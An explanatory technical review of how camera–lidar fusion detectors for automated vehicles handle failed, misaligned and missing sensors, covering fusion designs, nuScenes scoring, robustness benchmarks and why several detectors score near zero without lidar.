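# How camera–lidar fusion detectors cope with failed, misaligned and missing sensors

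## How does a detector combine camera and lidar, and how can each sensor fail?

A fusion detector is a neural network that takes camera images and lidar points and outputs 3D boxes around the objects near a vehicle. Many automated vehicles use one to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Cameras and lidars measure different things, so a network that receives both usually detects more than a network that receives only one, but it also comes to depend on both. On the road, a sensor can break, get dirty, shift on its mount or deliver its data late. How much this harms detection depends largely on where the network combines the camera and lidar data.

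### What the two sensors measure

A camera records how much light arrives from each direction. A lens focuses the light on a silicon chip with millions of tiny receivers, each receiver turns the photons that hit it into an electrical charge, and electronics convert the charges into pixel values (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*). The receivers cannot distinguish colours, so a mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers them, and a processor fills in the missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. The image is dense and full of colour and texture, but it contains no distances. A small car nearby and a large one far away can cover the same pixels, so a network has to infer distance from context. According to *SARFusion* (2026), this works worst for objects that are distant, partly hidden or have little texture.

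A lidar measures distance directly by firing a short pulse of infrared laser light and timing the echo. The distance is $R = \frac{1}{2}c\tau$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $\tau$ the round-trip time, so the echo from a car 30 metres away arrives after about 200 nanoseconds. The sensor sweeps its beams across the scene to build a point cloud, a list of 3D positions with the strength of the echo at each. It detects an echo only if the echo stands out from the background of sunlight. The receiver modelled in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) needs a pulse at least five times as strong as the typical noise. The power of the echo rises with the reflectivity of the surface and falls at least as fast as the square of the distance, so a dark or distant object may return no detectable echo.

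A lidar point cloud is sparse even when the sensor is working properly. *PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) shows a pedestrian and a pole, both 25 metres from the vehicle, that look nearly identical in the lidar data but are easy to tell apart in the camera image.

### nuScenes and its two scores

Much of the research on fusion detectors uses *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, recorded in Boston and Singapore. The recording cars carried six cameras, which together cover 360 degrees, and one 32-beam lidar, which spins 20 times a second and measures distances up to about 70 metres to within 2 centimetres. Each camera fires when the lidar sweeps across the centre of that camera's view, so the images and lidar data line up closely in time. Human annotators marked the objects twice per second of recording.

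Annotators marked each object with a box defined by seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for heading. A detector must predict these seven numbers, along with a class such as "car" or "bicycle" and a confidence score. The nuScenes benchmark also requires the object's speed and attributes, such as whether a person is sitting or standing.

The main accuracy score is mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object's centre, measured on the ground. Lowering the confidence required of a box raises recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) and usually lowers precision (the share of its boxes that are correct). Average precision is the normalised area under the precision–recall curve, excluding the parts where either is below 10%. mAP is the mean over ten object classes and four distance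 thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A box that is 1.5 metres off therefore counts as correct only at the 2 and 4 metre thresholds. Caesar and colleagues preferred centre distance to the older measure of box overlap because a small position error can leave a pedestrian's box with no overlap.

The second score is the nuScenes Detection Score, NDS. It adds five average errors, measured on boxes within 2 metres of a real object: position, size, heading, speed and attributes. With every term as a fraction,

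$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, e_k)\big)\Big]$$

where $e_k$ are the five errors. Half the score is mAP and half is the quality of the boxes.

A comparison in the original paper shows why both numbers are useful. PointPillars, an early lidar-only detector, and MonoDIS, a camera-only one, had almost the same mAP, 30.5 and 30.4 out of 100, but PointPillars had the higher NDS, 45.3 against 38.4. Its average position error was 0.52 metres against 0.74 for MonoDIS, and its average speed error was 0.32 metres per second against 1.55. The detectors also had opposite strengths despite their similar mAP, and differences like these are the main reason for fusing the two sensors. PointPillars led by 68.4 to 47.8 on cars, while MonoDIS led by 24.5 to 1.1 on bicycles, which are thin and return few lidar points.

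### Early, deep and late fusion

Early fusion combines the camera and lidar data before the main detection network runs. In PointPainting, an image network first gives every pixel a score for each class. The software then projects each lidar point into the image, using the extrinsic calibration (the rotation and translation between the sensors), and appends that pixel's scores to the point. On nuScenes, this adds eleven class scores to each point's position, reflectance and time. An ordinary lidar detector then processes the points. Vora and colleagues raised one such detector from 40.1 to 46.4 mAP this way. However, image information enters only where a lidar point lands, so the camera cannot help detect an object without points. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that with a 32-beam lidar, less than 5% of the camera's features match a lidar point.

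Deep fusion gives each sensor its own network and merges the networks' features partway through. Features are the lists of numbers a network uses to describe a patch of image or a region of space. Further layers turn the merged features into boxes. *TriLICT* (2026) calls feature-level fusion the dominant approach. In *CLOCs*, Pang, Morris and Radha (2020) call deep fusion the most complicated approach and doubt that the complexity is always worthwhile. The boundary between deep and early fusion is loose. *TriLICT* classes PointPainting as feature-level fusion, while *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review, classes it as early fusion.

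Late fusion runs two complete detectors and merges their outputs. In CLOCs, one detector draws 2D boxes on the image and another draws 3D boxes from the lidar. CLOCs projects each 3D box into the image and measures its overlap with the 2D boxes. A small network then uses the overlap, the two confidence scores and the object's distance to rescore the 3D box. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, this raised one lidar detector's average precision from 72.55 to 78.45 on cars of moderate difficulty. The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) rates late fusion as efficient but limited, because the merging step doesn't use the detectors' rich intermediate features.

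Whether a late-fusion detector can survive the loss of a sensor depends on which of its parts produce 3D boxes. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) lists surviving such a loss as a benefit of late fusion, but it is describing a pair of detectors that each produce 3D boxes. CLOCs creates no 3D boxes of its own and instead rescores those from the lidar detector. It keeps a lidar box that has no match from the camera detector, flagging it as unmatched, but if the lidar detector produces no boxes, CLOCs has nothing to rescore.

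### One car, two designs

Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead of a nuScenes vehicle, in plain view of its front camera and lidar. Two deep-fusion designs handle this case quite differently.

BEVFusion, by Liu and colleagues, combines camera and lidar data on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a map of the scene seen from above. The lidar data fit onto this grid easily. A network converts the points into features in small 3D cells and flattens these vertically, which places the visible surfaces of a car 30 metres ahead in the correct squares.

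A camera pixel gives a direction but no distance, so the network has to estimate depth. It first condenses each image into a map of 32 by 88 feature cells. For every cell, it estimates the probability of each of 118 depths, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps, and places a copy of the cell's features at each depth along the line of sight, weighted by that probability. If the estimate for the car is sharp, most of the weight falls near 30 metres, whereas a vague estimate spreads it along the line of sight. Six cameras produce about two million of these weighted points per frame, and the network pools those that fall in the same square.

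Every square now holds a list of lidar features and a list of camera features, which BEVFusion concatenates, or joins end to end. Convolutional layers then mix each square's features with those of its neighbours, which evens out small mismatches from wrong depth estimates. A last stage marks the centres of likely objects on a heatmap and estimates their size, heading and speed. Neither stream depends on the other before concatenation, so camera features still reach the grid if the lidar fails, but the later layers were trained with both lists filled in.

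*TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) begins with the lidar alone. Its network turns the points into BEV features and predicts a heatmap for each class. The car appears as a peak on the "car" heatmap. The network turns the highest peaks across all classes into object queries, which are vectors that each represent one possible object. Each query is updated with information from the sensor features through attention, a weighted lookup in which the network learns which features matter. The car's query first attends to the lidar features and the other queries, and the network uses the result to predict a complete first box.

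Only then do the images come in. The software projects the first box into the front camera's image, and the query attends to the image features around it. A mask keeps the lookup local by weighting the image cell $(i,j)$ with

$$M_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-c_x)^2+(j-c_y)^2}{\sigma r^2}\right)$$

where $(c_x, c_y)$ is the projected centre of the box, $r$ the radius of a circle around its projected corners and $\sigma$ a setting for how quickly the weight fades. The final box comes from the updated query.

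This order makes the detector depend more on lidar than on cameras. It can still produce the first box without images, and Bai and colleagues point out that a vehicle that knows its cameras have failed can switch the image stage off. If there are no lidar points, however, the detector has no peak to start from. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a robustness benchmark, states that TransFusion's queries rely solely on the point cloud. That is slightly too strong for the full model, which averages in a second heatmap that contains image information. But the network builds this heatmap by attention between image features and lidar features, so it hardly lets the cameras find objects independently of lidar.

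### Two detectors named BEVFusion

A second, unrelated team published a detector under the same name in the same month, May 2022. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, also let two independent streams meet on a BEV grid, and they did so specifically because earlier designs failed without lidar. After concatenation their network applies a convolution and then multiplies each feature channel by a weight between 0 and 1, which it computes from the channel's average over the whole map. The two detectors differ in their clean scores, meaning their scores on undamaged data:

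| Detector | Institutions | Validation set, mAP / NDS | Test set, mAP / NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, Liu and colleagues | MIT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, OmniML | 68.5 / 71.4 | 70.2 / 72.9 |
| BEVFusion, Liang and colleagues | Peking University, Alibaba, Sun Yat-sen University | 67.9 / 71.0 | 69.2 / 71.8 |
| The same, with extra data augmentation on the grid | as above | 69.6 / 72.1 | 71.3 / 73.3 |

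*Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a validation score of 68.5 for the BEVFusion model it tested, which suggests the MIT version. However, clean scores vary slightly between papers. TransFusion's validation mAP is 67.5 in the paper by Liu and colleagues, 67.2 in Zhu and colleagues and 66.7 in MultiCorrupt. That spread is wider than the 0.6-point gap between the two plain BEVFusions, so the authors' names identify the version more reliably than the score.

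### How the sensors fail

The physical causes of sensor failure are fairly well catalogued. Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber (2020), in *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors*, sort the faults of cameras, radars and lidars into seven classes. Ceccarelli and Secci go through the camera part by part, and Yu and colleagues add causes from their own experience with vehicles. Put together, and with a view to what the detector receives, the main kinds are these:

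| Failure | What reaches the detector | Physical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | No points, or no images | Sensor damage, electrical overload, overheating, water in the housing |
| Fewer beams or points | A thinner point cloud | Defective transmitter or receiver; dirt, water or ice on the cover; fog, rain or snow |
| Limited field of view | Points from only part of the circle | Something blocking the lidar, or a lidar that faces only forwards |
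| Objects that return no points | A normal scan with a gap at one object | Dark or wet surfaces that reflect too little |
| Dirty or damaged lens | Blurred or partly hidden images | Mud, rain, ice, condensation, scratches from gravel |
| Calibration drift | Good data in the wrong relative position | Vibration, a loose mount |
| Late or frozen data | Data from an earlier moment | Unstable on-board computer, too little cable bandwidth, a faulty connection |

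Researchers call the complete absence of points a lidar drop and the complete absence of images a camera drop. The nuScenes car has one lidar and six cameras, so a lidar drop takes only one broken sensor, while a camera drop takes six. Other vehicles carry more sensors, and Liu and colleagues cite 29 cameras and 5 lidars on Waymo's cars. Most commercial lidars steer the beam with moving mirrors or lenses, and Guo warns that the bearings can fail from fatigue.

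Dirt can almost completely blind a lidar. For *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, engineers drove a test vehicle off-road in Nevada through mud and puddles, and after one day the front lidar detected almost nothing. When they reproduced the mud on the cover, the number of points on a test target fell by up to 99.9%. Although this is an extreme case, *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* cites earlier work in which tiny droplets of dew blinded a lidar completely.

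Lidar can also miss a single object, which is a subtler failure because the rest of the scan can look normal. Yu and colleagues show a white car and a black car side by side on a rainy day. The white car has a normal set of points, but the black one has almost none, as one would expect if its echoes fell below the receiver's threshold. A limited field of view is often not a fault, since some vehicles carry only a forward-facing lidar. But a detector trained on full-circle data has the same gap in its input whether the cause is a fault or the vehicle's design.

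Cameras tend to sit lower on the vehicle than the lidar, to cover the area close to the car that a roof lidar cannot see. This puts them closer to road spray. Ceccarelli and Secci report that a lidar's laser can also damage a camera's image chip and leave permanent bright lines across the picture, though they consider this very rare.

With calibration drift and late data, each sensor may be working perfectly, but their data don't line up. Drift is a growing error in the extrinsic calibration, and Yu and colleagues note that it can build up with mileage. When data arrive late, the detector fuses camera and lidar data from different moments. Yu and colleagues write that, in rare cases, one sensor's frame can stay frozen for more than a minute. A frozen image is as sharp as a live one. Benchmarks imitate most of these failures by deleting, altering or delaying parts of recorded data.

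All of the above are sensor failures, meaning accidental losses or degradations of a sensor's data. An attack is a deliberate change to the content or timing of that data, intended to cause errors. The same physical effect can be either a failure or an attack. Stray light from another car's lidar is a failure, but Goelles and colleagues class similar interference as a security attack when someone produces it on purpose.

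## How do benchmarks imitate sensor failure, and what do their scores mean?

Public driving datasets contain few recordings of broken lidars or loose camera mounts, so researchers simulate these failures. They take the validation set of an ordinary dataset such as nuScenes, alter the images or lidar points according to fixed rules, and compare a detector's score on the altered data with its score on the original data. The annotations stay the same because a sensor failure doesn't change where the objects are. Four groups of benchmarks work this way, but their rules differ so much that a detector can seem robust on one benchmark and not on another.

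### Four sets of recipes

The first group, nuScenes-R and Waymo-R, comes from *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, in which Yu and colleagues simulated seven faults they knew from real vehicles. Two damage the lidar data, by narrowing the field of view or by deleting all the points on an object with a probability of 50%. Two damage the images, by removing some of them or by covering the lens with dirt. One shifts the camera calibration, and the last two freeze the lidar or the cameras on an old frame. To simulate dirt, the team sprayed mud on transparent film, photographed the film against a white background, and pasted the mud spots onto the dataset's images. For frozen data, they tested nine levels, found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as the share of frozen frames rose, and kept only the 50% level.

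In 2023, *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, by Dong, Kang and colleagues, introduced KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. It defines 27 corruptions: four kinds of weather, ten kinds of sensor noise or data loss, three effects of motion, eight that damage or deform individual objects, and two misalignments. One of the motion cases imitates errors in motion compensation, which corrects a lidar sweep for the car's own movement during the sweep. Each corruption has five severities, which makes 135 variants. The team tested 24 models, 11 of them on KITTI-C, 10 on nuScenes-C and 3 on Waymo-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions because KITTI has box annotations only in front of the car, which rules out the field-of-view case, and lacks the position and time data needed for motion compensation errors and frozen frames.

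MultiCorrupt, by Beemelmanns and colleagues, compares five fusion detectors under ten corruptions at three severities. Its software writes a damaged copy of nuScenes. The toolkit of Yu and colleagues instead alters the data as a detector loads them, so it is harder to use with many different detectors. MultiCorrupt also keeps fog consistent across the sensors by converting the lidar fog settings into settings for the image fog.

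*MSC-Bench* (2025), by Hao, Liu and colleagues, is the newest of the four. Six of its 16 cases combine a camera fault with a lidar fault. The team tested six fusion detectors and four networks that draw road maps. An earlier benchmark for such map networks, *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024), also combined camera and lidar faults.

| Fault | nuScenes-R, Waymo-R | nuScenes-C, Waymo-C | MultiCorrupt | MSC-Bench |
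|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost points or beams | – | 6–30% of points deleted | 70–90% of points deleted; 16, 8 or 4 of 32 beams left | 8, 16 or 20 beams deleted; 75–95% of certain echoes deleted |
| Narrow lidar view | 180° or 120° left; total loss tested separately | 210° down to 90° left | – | – |
| Lost points on objects | All points, for about half the objects | 30–70% of the points in part of an object | – | – |
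| Lidar interference | – | 0.4–2% of points displaced | – | 3–12% |
| Missing images | Front camera gone, or all but the front | – | Each image dropped with probability 20, 40 or 60% | 2, 4 or 5 cameras gone; 2, 4 or 5 of every 6 frames lost |
| Degraded images | Photographed mud | Three kinds of noise, motion blur | Darkness, overexposure, motion blur (which also jitters the lidar points) | Motion blur, as MultiCorrupt |
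| Misalignment | 1–5° and 0.5–1 cm, for each camera | Random noise on the calibration matrix | 1, 2 or 3°, with probability 20, 40 or 60% | As MultiCorrupt |
| Late data | Half of all frames frozen | Frozen for 2–10 frames | Frozen with probability 20, 40 or 60% | As MultiCorrupt |
| Weather | – | Snow, rain, fog, strong sun | Fog with 300, 150 or 50 m visibility; snow | As MultiCorrupt |

Benchmarks can use similar names for corruptions of very different severity. The harshest thinning of the point cloud in nuScenes-C deletes 30% of the points, while the mildest in MultiCorrupt deletes 70%.

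None of the four headline averages in the table includes a lidar drop, which many readers would expect to be the main test. Yu and colleagues ran one, and all three fusion detectors they tested scored zero, but their field-of-view column counts only the 120° view. Complete camera loss is almost as rare. Yu and colleagues remove either the front camera or all the others, and MSC-Bench leaves at least one camera in its camera-crash case. At MultiCorrupt's harshest level, each image disappears with probability 0.6, so all six disappear together in about one frame in 21 ($0.6^6 \approx 0.047$).

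No later benchmark seems to have replaced these for fusion detectors. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses the 27 corruptions of KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, and *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses MultiCorrupt. Other recent projects have different targets. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies 12 corruptions to video from forward-facing cameras only, and *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests vision-language driving models with corruptions much like those in nuScenes-C. The closest successor is a toolkit that Possenti, Cianca and colleagues describe in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It has 94 fault routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) and labels every damaged frame with the type and severity of the fault. So far they have published example images and scans, but no detector scores.

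### From scores to ratios

The usual summary is the retention ratio, the score under failure divided by the clean score. If $P_{d,l}$ is a detector's score under fault $d$ at severity $l$, with $N_d$ faults and $N_l$ severities, then

$$R = \frac{\bar{P}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

TransFusion, which starts from lidar and uses the images later, has a clean mAP of 66.9 on nuScenes-R. It scores 65.9 with frozen images, 64.9 with missing images, 65.5 with dirty lenses and 66.5 with shifted calibration. The average across these four camera cases is 65.7, or 0.98 of the clean score.

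Yu and colleagues give two figures for TransFusion's average over the lidar cases, 26.9 in the 2022 preprint and 29.4 in the 2023 workshop version. The preprint's individual scores are 33.4 for frozen lidar, 20.3 for the 120° view and 34.6 for missing objects, which average 29.4. The mean of the first two is 26.9, so the preprint's average evidently left out missing objects. The workshop version also changes the lidar ratio from 0.40 to 0.44, TransFusion's average over all seven cases from 52.8 to 50.2, and its overall ratio from 0.79 to 0.75.

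Beemelmanns and colleagues call the ratio $R$ resistance ability, and Hao and colleagues call it the resilience score. Dong and colleagues instead report the fraction of the score lost, $1 - R$, as the relative corruption error.

MultiCorrupt adds a comparison with a baseline model, the MIT version of BEVFusion. For corruption $c$, with $M_{c,s}$ the detector's score at severity $s$ and $B_{c,s}$ the baseline's, the relative resistance ability is

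$$\text{RRA}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{3} M_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{3} B_{c,s}} - 1$$

A positive RRA means that the detector outscored BEVFusion on the damaged data. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe this as superior robustness, but the formula leaves out clean scores, so a detector can get a positive RRA just because it scores higher on clean data. SparseFusion, another detector in their comparison, has a clean NDS of 73.15 against BEVFusion's 71.44. Under motion blur it loses a larger share of its score, retaining 84.8% while BEVFusion retains 86.6%. It still scores slightly higher on the blurred data, at roughly 62.0 against 61.9, so its RRA is +0.28%.

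### What a high ratio can hide

A detector that makes little use of its cameras will perform almost as well when they fail. Yu and colleagues suspect that this explains TransFusion's 0.98. They note in the preprint that fusing the images improves TransFusion by only 1.5 NDS.

The extreme case is CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector. It has a clean mAP of 56.8 on nuScenes-R and scores 26.1, 15.6 and 28.4 in the three lidar cases. Yu and colleagues reasonably leave its four camera cells empty, but camera faults can't affect CenterPoint, so each cell could be filled with 56.8. The average over all seven cases is then 42.5 and the ratio 0.75, the same as TransFusion's. The overall ratio therefore does not distinguish a fusion detector that copes with camera failure from a detector that has no cameras. On the lidar cases alone, where the two are comparable, CenterPoint's ratio is 0.41 and TransFusion's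 is 0.44. Dong and colleagues warn about the same problem in their own averages, which cover different corruptions for lidar-only, camera-only and fusion models.

A low clean score also raises the ratio. On nuScenes-R, PointAugmenting, an early-fusion detector, has an overall ratio of 0.68, and MVX-Net, another fusion detector, has 0.62. But MVX-Net is more accurate under failure, averaging 37.7 mAP against PointAugmenting's 31.9. PointAugmenting's ratio is higher because its clean score is only 46.9, against 61.0 for MVX-Net.

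The choice between mAP and NDS matters even more. With a 120° lidar view, TransFusion retains 30% of its mAP but 65% of its NDS. Half of NDS measures the quality of boxes that match a real object, so that half leaves out missed objects. By the definition of NDS, this half of TransFusion's score falls only from 74.9 on clean data to 71.3 with the narrow view, although the detector then misses most of the objects. MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench compute their ratios from NDS, which makes the losses look milder than they would with mAP.

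Even when benchmarks all use NDS, the result depends on their mix of faults. TransFusion's overall ratio is 0.87 on nuScenes-R, 0.82 on MultiCorrupt and 0.60 on MSC-Bench. The ratios differ partly because MSC-Bench has more lidar faults and includes double faults.

TransFusion retains 98.5% of its NDS in MultiCorrupt's missing-camera case but only 71.5% in MSC-Bench's camera-crash case. The number of missing cameras can't explain this gap, because TransFusion still retains 98% on nuScenes-R with five of the six cameras missing. One possible cause is what the network receives in place of a missing image. *Cocoon* (2024), for example, defines a camera blackout as the images turning entirely black, and a network may treat a black image differently from an absent one. The gap is much larger than the gains that researchers report for new methods. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization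 for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an improvement of 1.2% under camera dropout as state of the art.

MSC-Bench's figures for BEVFusion call for particular caution. Hao and colleagues report that BEVFusion retains 30.25% of its NDS when the lidar loses beams, and exactly 30.25% when the cameras crash as well. For the other two lidar faults, adding a camera crash changes the figure by at most 0.01 points. Yet a camera crash with a working lidar lowers BEVFusion's score by more than a third. A detector that depends this much on its cameras should score lower when they fail along with the lidar, so the matching figures look like the result of an error in the test set-up.

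Training can also inflate a score. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned MVX-Net on three of their own camera faults, and by the preprint's averages its overall ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.69. Part of that gain arose because the ratio divides by the clean score, which fell from 61.0 to 59.4 mAP. Dividing by the old clean score would give a ratio of only 0.67. The average over the lidar cases fell from 26.4 to 24.6.

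Other overlaps between training and test faults are looser. CMT, the detector with the best average in MultiCorrupt, was trained with randomly missing sensors, and Beemelmanns and colleagues think this contributed to its robustness. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports nuScenes-C results for a detector trained with modality dropout, which removes all data from one sensor at random. It lists 20 corruption types where the original benchmark has 27, so its average of 68.5 mAP is not directly comparable with the published averages of older detectors. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), a driving-simulator study, takes its training and test faults from the same catalogue. However, it uses separate random seeds for testing and makes some test faults stronger than any in training, which is a fairer check than reusing the training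 faults unchanged.

*SARFusion* complains more broadly that many robust methods concentrate on predefined corruptions. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats published results as context and bases its claims on baselines that its researchers reran under the same conditions, which seems sensible given these differences.

### The surviving-sensor criterion

Yu and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't use ratios. When both sensors work, a fusion detector should clearly beat any detector that uses only one of them. When one sensor fails, it should do no worse than a detector built for the other sensor alone. In the preprint, they add that late fusion should replace any design that misses this standard.

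Comparison with a camera-only detector is a more useful test than the ratio, since a vehicle with a dead lidar and six good cameras could in principle switch to such a detector. When the lidar is dropped, TransFusion scores zero, while DETR3D, the camera-only detector in the same study, scores 34.9 mAP.

Partial failures are less clear-cut because the two metrics disagree. In the three lidar cases, TransFusion scores 33.4, 20.3 and 34.6 mAP, all below DETR3D's 34.9, though two are only slightly below. Its NDS scores of 52.3, 45.8 and 53.6 are all above DETR3D's 43.4. mAP is probably the more reliable measure here because NDS penalises missed objects so little.

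The result also depends on which single-sensor detector is used for comparison. BEVFormer, a camera-only detector that Dong and colleagues tested, has a clean mAP of 41.65, and against that score TransFusion's two narrow misses would become clear ones. The choice also matters when cameras fail. With only the front camera left, TransFusion has an NDS of 69.3, well above the 65.0 of the lidar-only CenterPoint. But if images account for only 1.5 of TransFusion's 70.9 NDS, its own lidar stage should reach about 69.4 without them, and TransFusion with one camera would have no advantage over it. A fair comparison needs a single-sensor detector of similar design and strength.

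### How realistic are the simulated failures?

Yu and colleagues apply one fault at a time to the whole dataset, although they acknowledge that such faults are rare on the road. A score therefore measures accuracy during a fault and doesn't reflect how often the fault happens.

Real faults can also coincide, as when mud covers both a camera and a lidar. When Dong and colleagues added noise to both sensors of the fusion detector Focals Conv, its accuracy fell below that of lidar-only detectors, which camera noise does not affect. In MSC-Bench, CMT retains 72% of its NDS when cameras crash, 65% when the lidar loses beams and 48% when both happen. Multiplying the first two gives 47%, so in this case the two faults act almost independently.

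The timing of simulated faults can be artificial too. MultiCorrupt misaligns the sensors in a random 20 to 60% of the data, whereas a camera on a bent bracket would be misaligned in every frame until someone fixed it.

Most comparisons between simulated and real damage concern the weather. Dong and colleagues used the weather labels in nuScenes to compare their simulated rain with real rainy scenes. TransFusion scored about the same in both, with 65.4 mAP in simulated rain and 66.6 in real rain. The camera-only BEVFormer scored 25.0 in simulated rain and 44.0 in real rain, so the simulated rain in the images is apparently much too harsh. Dong and colleagues point out that the models still rank in the same order.

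*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares how well models perform on camera images of simulated and real bad conditions. The correlation is 0.87 for snow and 0.68 for fog, but only 0.27 between artificially changed brightness and real night scenes. Overall, it concludes that synthetic corruptions are good enough for comparing models. Two other studies compare the data themselves. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) finds similar trends in the pixel values of simulated and real images. This is weak evidence, because two very different pictures can have the same mix of brightness. For lidar, *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) finds that simulated snow and fog closely resemble real snow and fog, both by eye and by a measure of distance between features.

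Even when a corruption is realistic, a detector's score depends partly on its training data. Simulated rain cuts the score of the lidar-only PointPillars from 78.4 to 36.2 for cars on KITTI-C, but its mAP on nuScenes-C stays at 27.7. Dong and colleagues think the results differ because nuScenes already contains bad weather, so models trained on it have learned to handle rain.

None of these comparisons covers a failing laser, a loose mount or a delayed data stream, which are the failures that matter most for fusion. Possenti and colleagues attribute this gap to public datasets of difficult driving, which mostly cover weather and largely lack hardware, calibration, firmware and compound faults. Researchers rely on engineering judgement to simulate these faults. Yu and colleagues, for instance, chose calibration errors of 1 to 5 degrees to match the range they considered realistic.

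Finally, detection scores may not predict how a car will drive. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 simulated corruptions to camera images and lidar points, first in recordings and then in the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street with a 30 km/h limit. Many of the lidar corruptions came from MultiCorrupt and from Dong and colleagues. Some corruptions that looked mild on the recordings led to lane departures or collisions, while others that badly hurt the offline scores had little visible effect on the driving. They tested a camera-only steering network and a lidar-only driving stack, so a comparable road test of a fusion detector would still be valuable.

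## How much accuracy is lost when one sensor drops out?

In 2022, the leading fusion detectors could not work without lidar. When Yu and colleagues deleted every lidar point and left all the cameras working, PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion each scored 0 mAP on both nuScenes-R and Waymo-R. Some newer detectors avoid this. *MambaFusion*, for example, keeps 67.3% of its mAP without lidar because its training included missing sensors. Detectors without such training still fail, including several released after 2022. Losing the cameras reduces accuracy far less, but often by more than adding them had improved it.

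### Why the score falls to zero

Yu and colleagues also narrowed the lidar's view in steps. These are the mAP scores on nuScenes-R, with the lidar-only CenterPoint for comparison:

| Detector | Full lidar | 180° view | 120° view | No lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 56.8 | 23.5 | 15.6 | 0 |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 19.5 | 13.3 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 0 |
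| TransFusion | 66.9 | 29.3 | 20.3 | 0 |

All three fusion detectors depend on lidar to use image information. TransFusion uses images only to refine candidates that come from the lidar. Yu and colleagues' version of MVX-Net projects every lidar point into the images and attaches the image features found there to the point. PointAugmenting also attaches image features to lidar points. Without lidar points, these detectors cannot use the images, however good they are.

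The same thing happens on a smaller scale when the lidar covers only part of the circle. With a 120° view, a third of the circle, TransFusion keeps 30% of its clean score, while CenterPoint, which uses no cameras, keeps 27%. On Waymo-R the two detectors score almost the same, at 30.2 and 30.3. The images therefore add very little in the two thirds that the lidar misses, even though the nuScenes cameras cover all of it.

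### Separate camera streams fail too

The two detectors named BEVFusion don't have this bottleneck, but later tests found that a separate camera stream isn't enough to maintain accuracy without lidar. In *MetaBEV*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the lidar features to zero in the MIT version, by Liu and colleagues, and its score fell to 0.5 mAP. *SB-BEVFusion* reports 1.1 mAP for a slightly modified copy of the MIT version.

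Park, Kim and colleagues, in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, re-tested both versions along with three other fusion detectors: DeepInteraction, UniTR and SparseFusion. They found the same collapse in all five. Their mAP scores for the lidar and camera faults are:

| Detector | Clean | 4 of 32 beams | 120° lidar view | No lidar | Object failure | All images black | Mud on lenses |
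|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Liu) | 68.5 | 46.4 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| BEVFusion (Liang) | 67.9 | 43.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 39.2 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 60.8 | 53.9 | 64.5 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 47.7 | 22.4 | 0.1 | 38.3 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 49.8 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 65.2 | 59.7 | 67.2 |

A BEVFusion network that the MIT team trained on cameras alone scores 35.6 mAP, so the images contain enough information to do much better. The problem must lie in the layers after the camera and lidar streams meet. Those layers were trained only with both sensors present, which did not prepare them to produce sensible boxes when the lidar half of their input is empty.

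Training probably also makes these layers rely more on lidar, because lidar locates objects better. Liang and colleagues added the same camera stream to three lidar detectors of increasing strength. This raised mAP by 18.4 points for PointPillars, 7.1 for CenterPoint and 3.0 for TransFusion-L, the lidar-only version of TransFusion. A network with a strong lidar stream therefore has little to gain in training from relying on the images.

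Ge and colleagues' own detector, MetaBEV, supports the view that training matters more than architecture. Its fusion layers can accept camera features, lidar features or both, but after ordinary training with both sensors present, it scored only 2.9 mAP without lidar.

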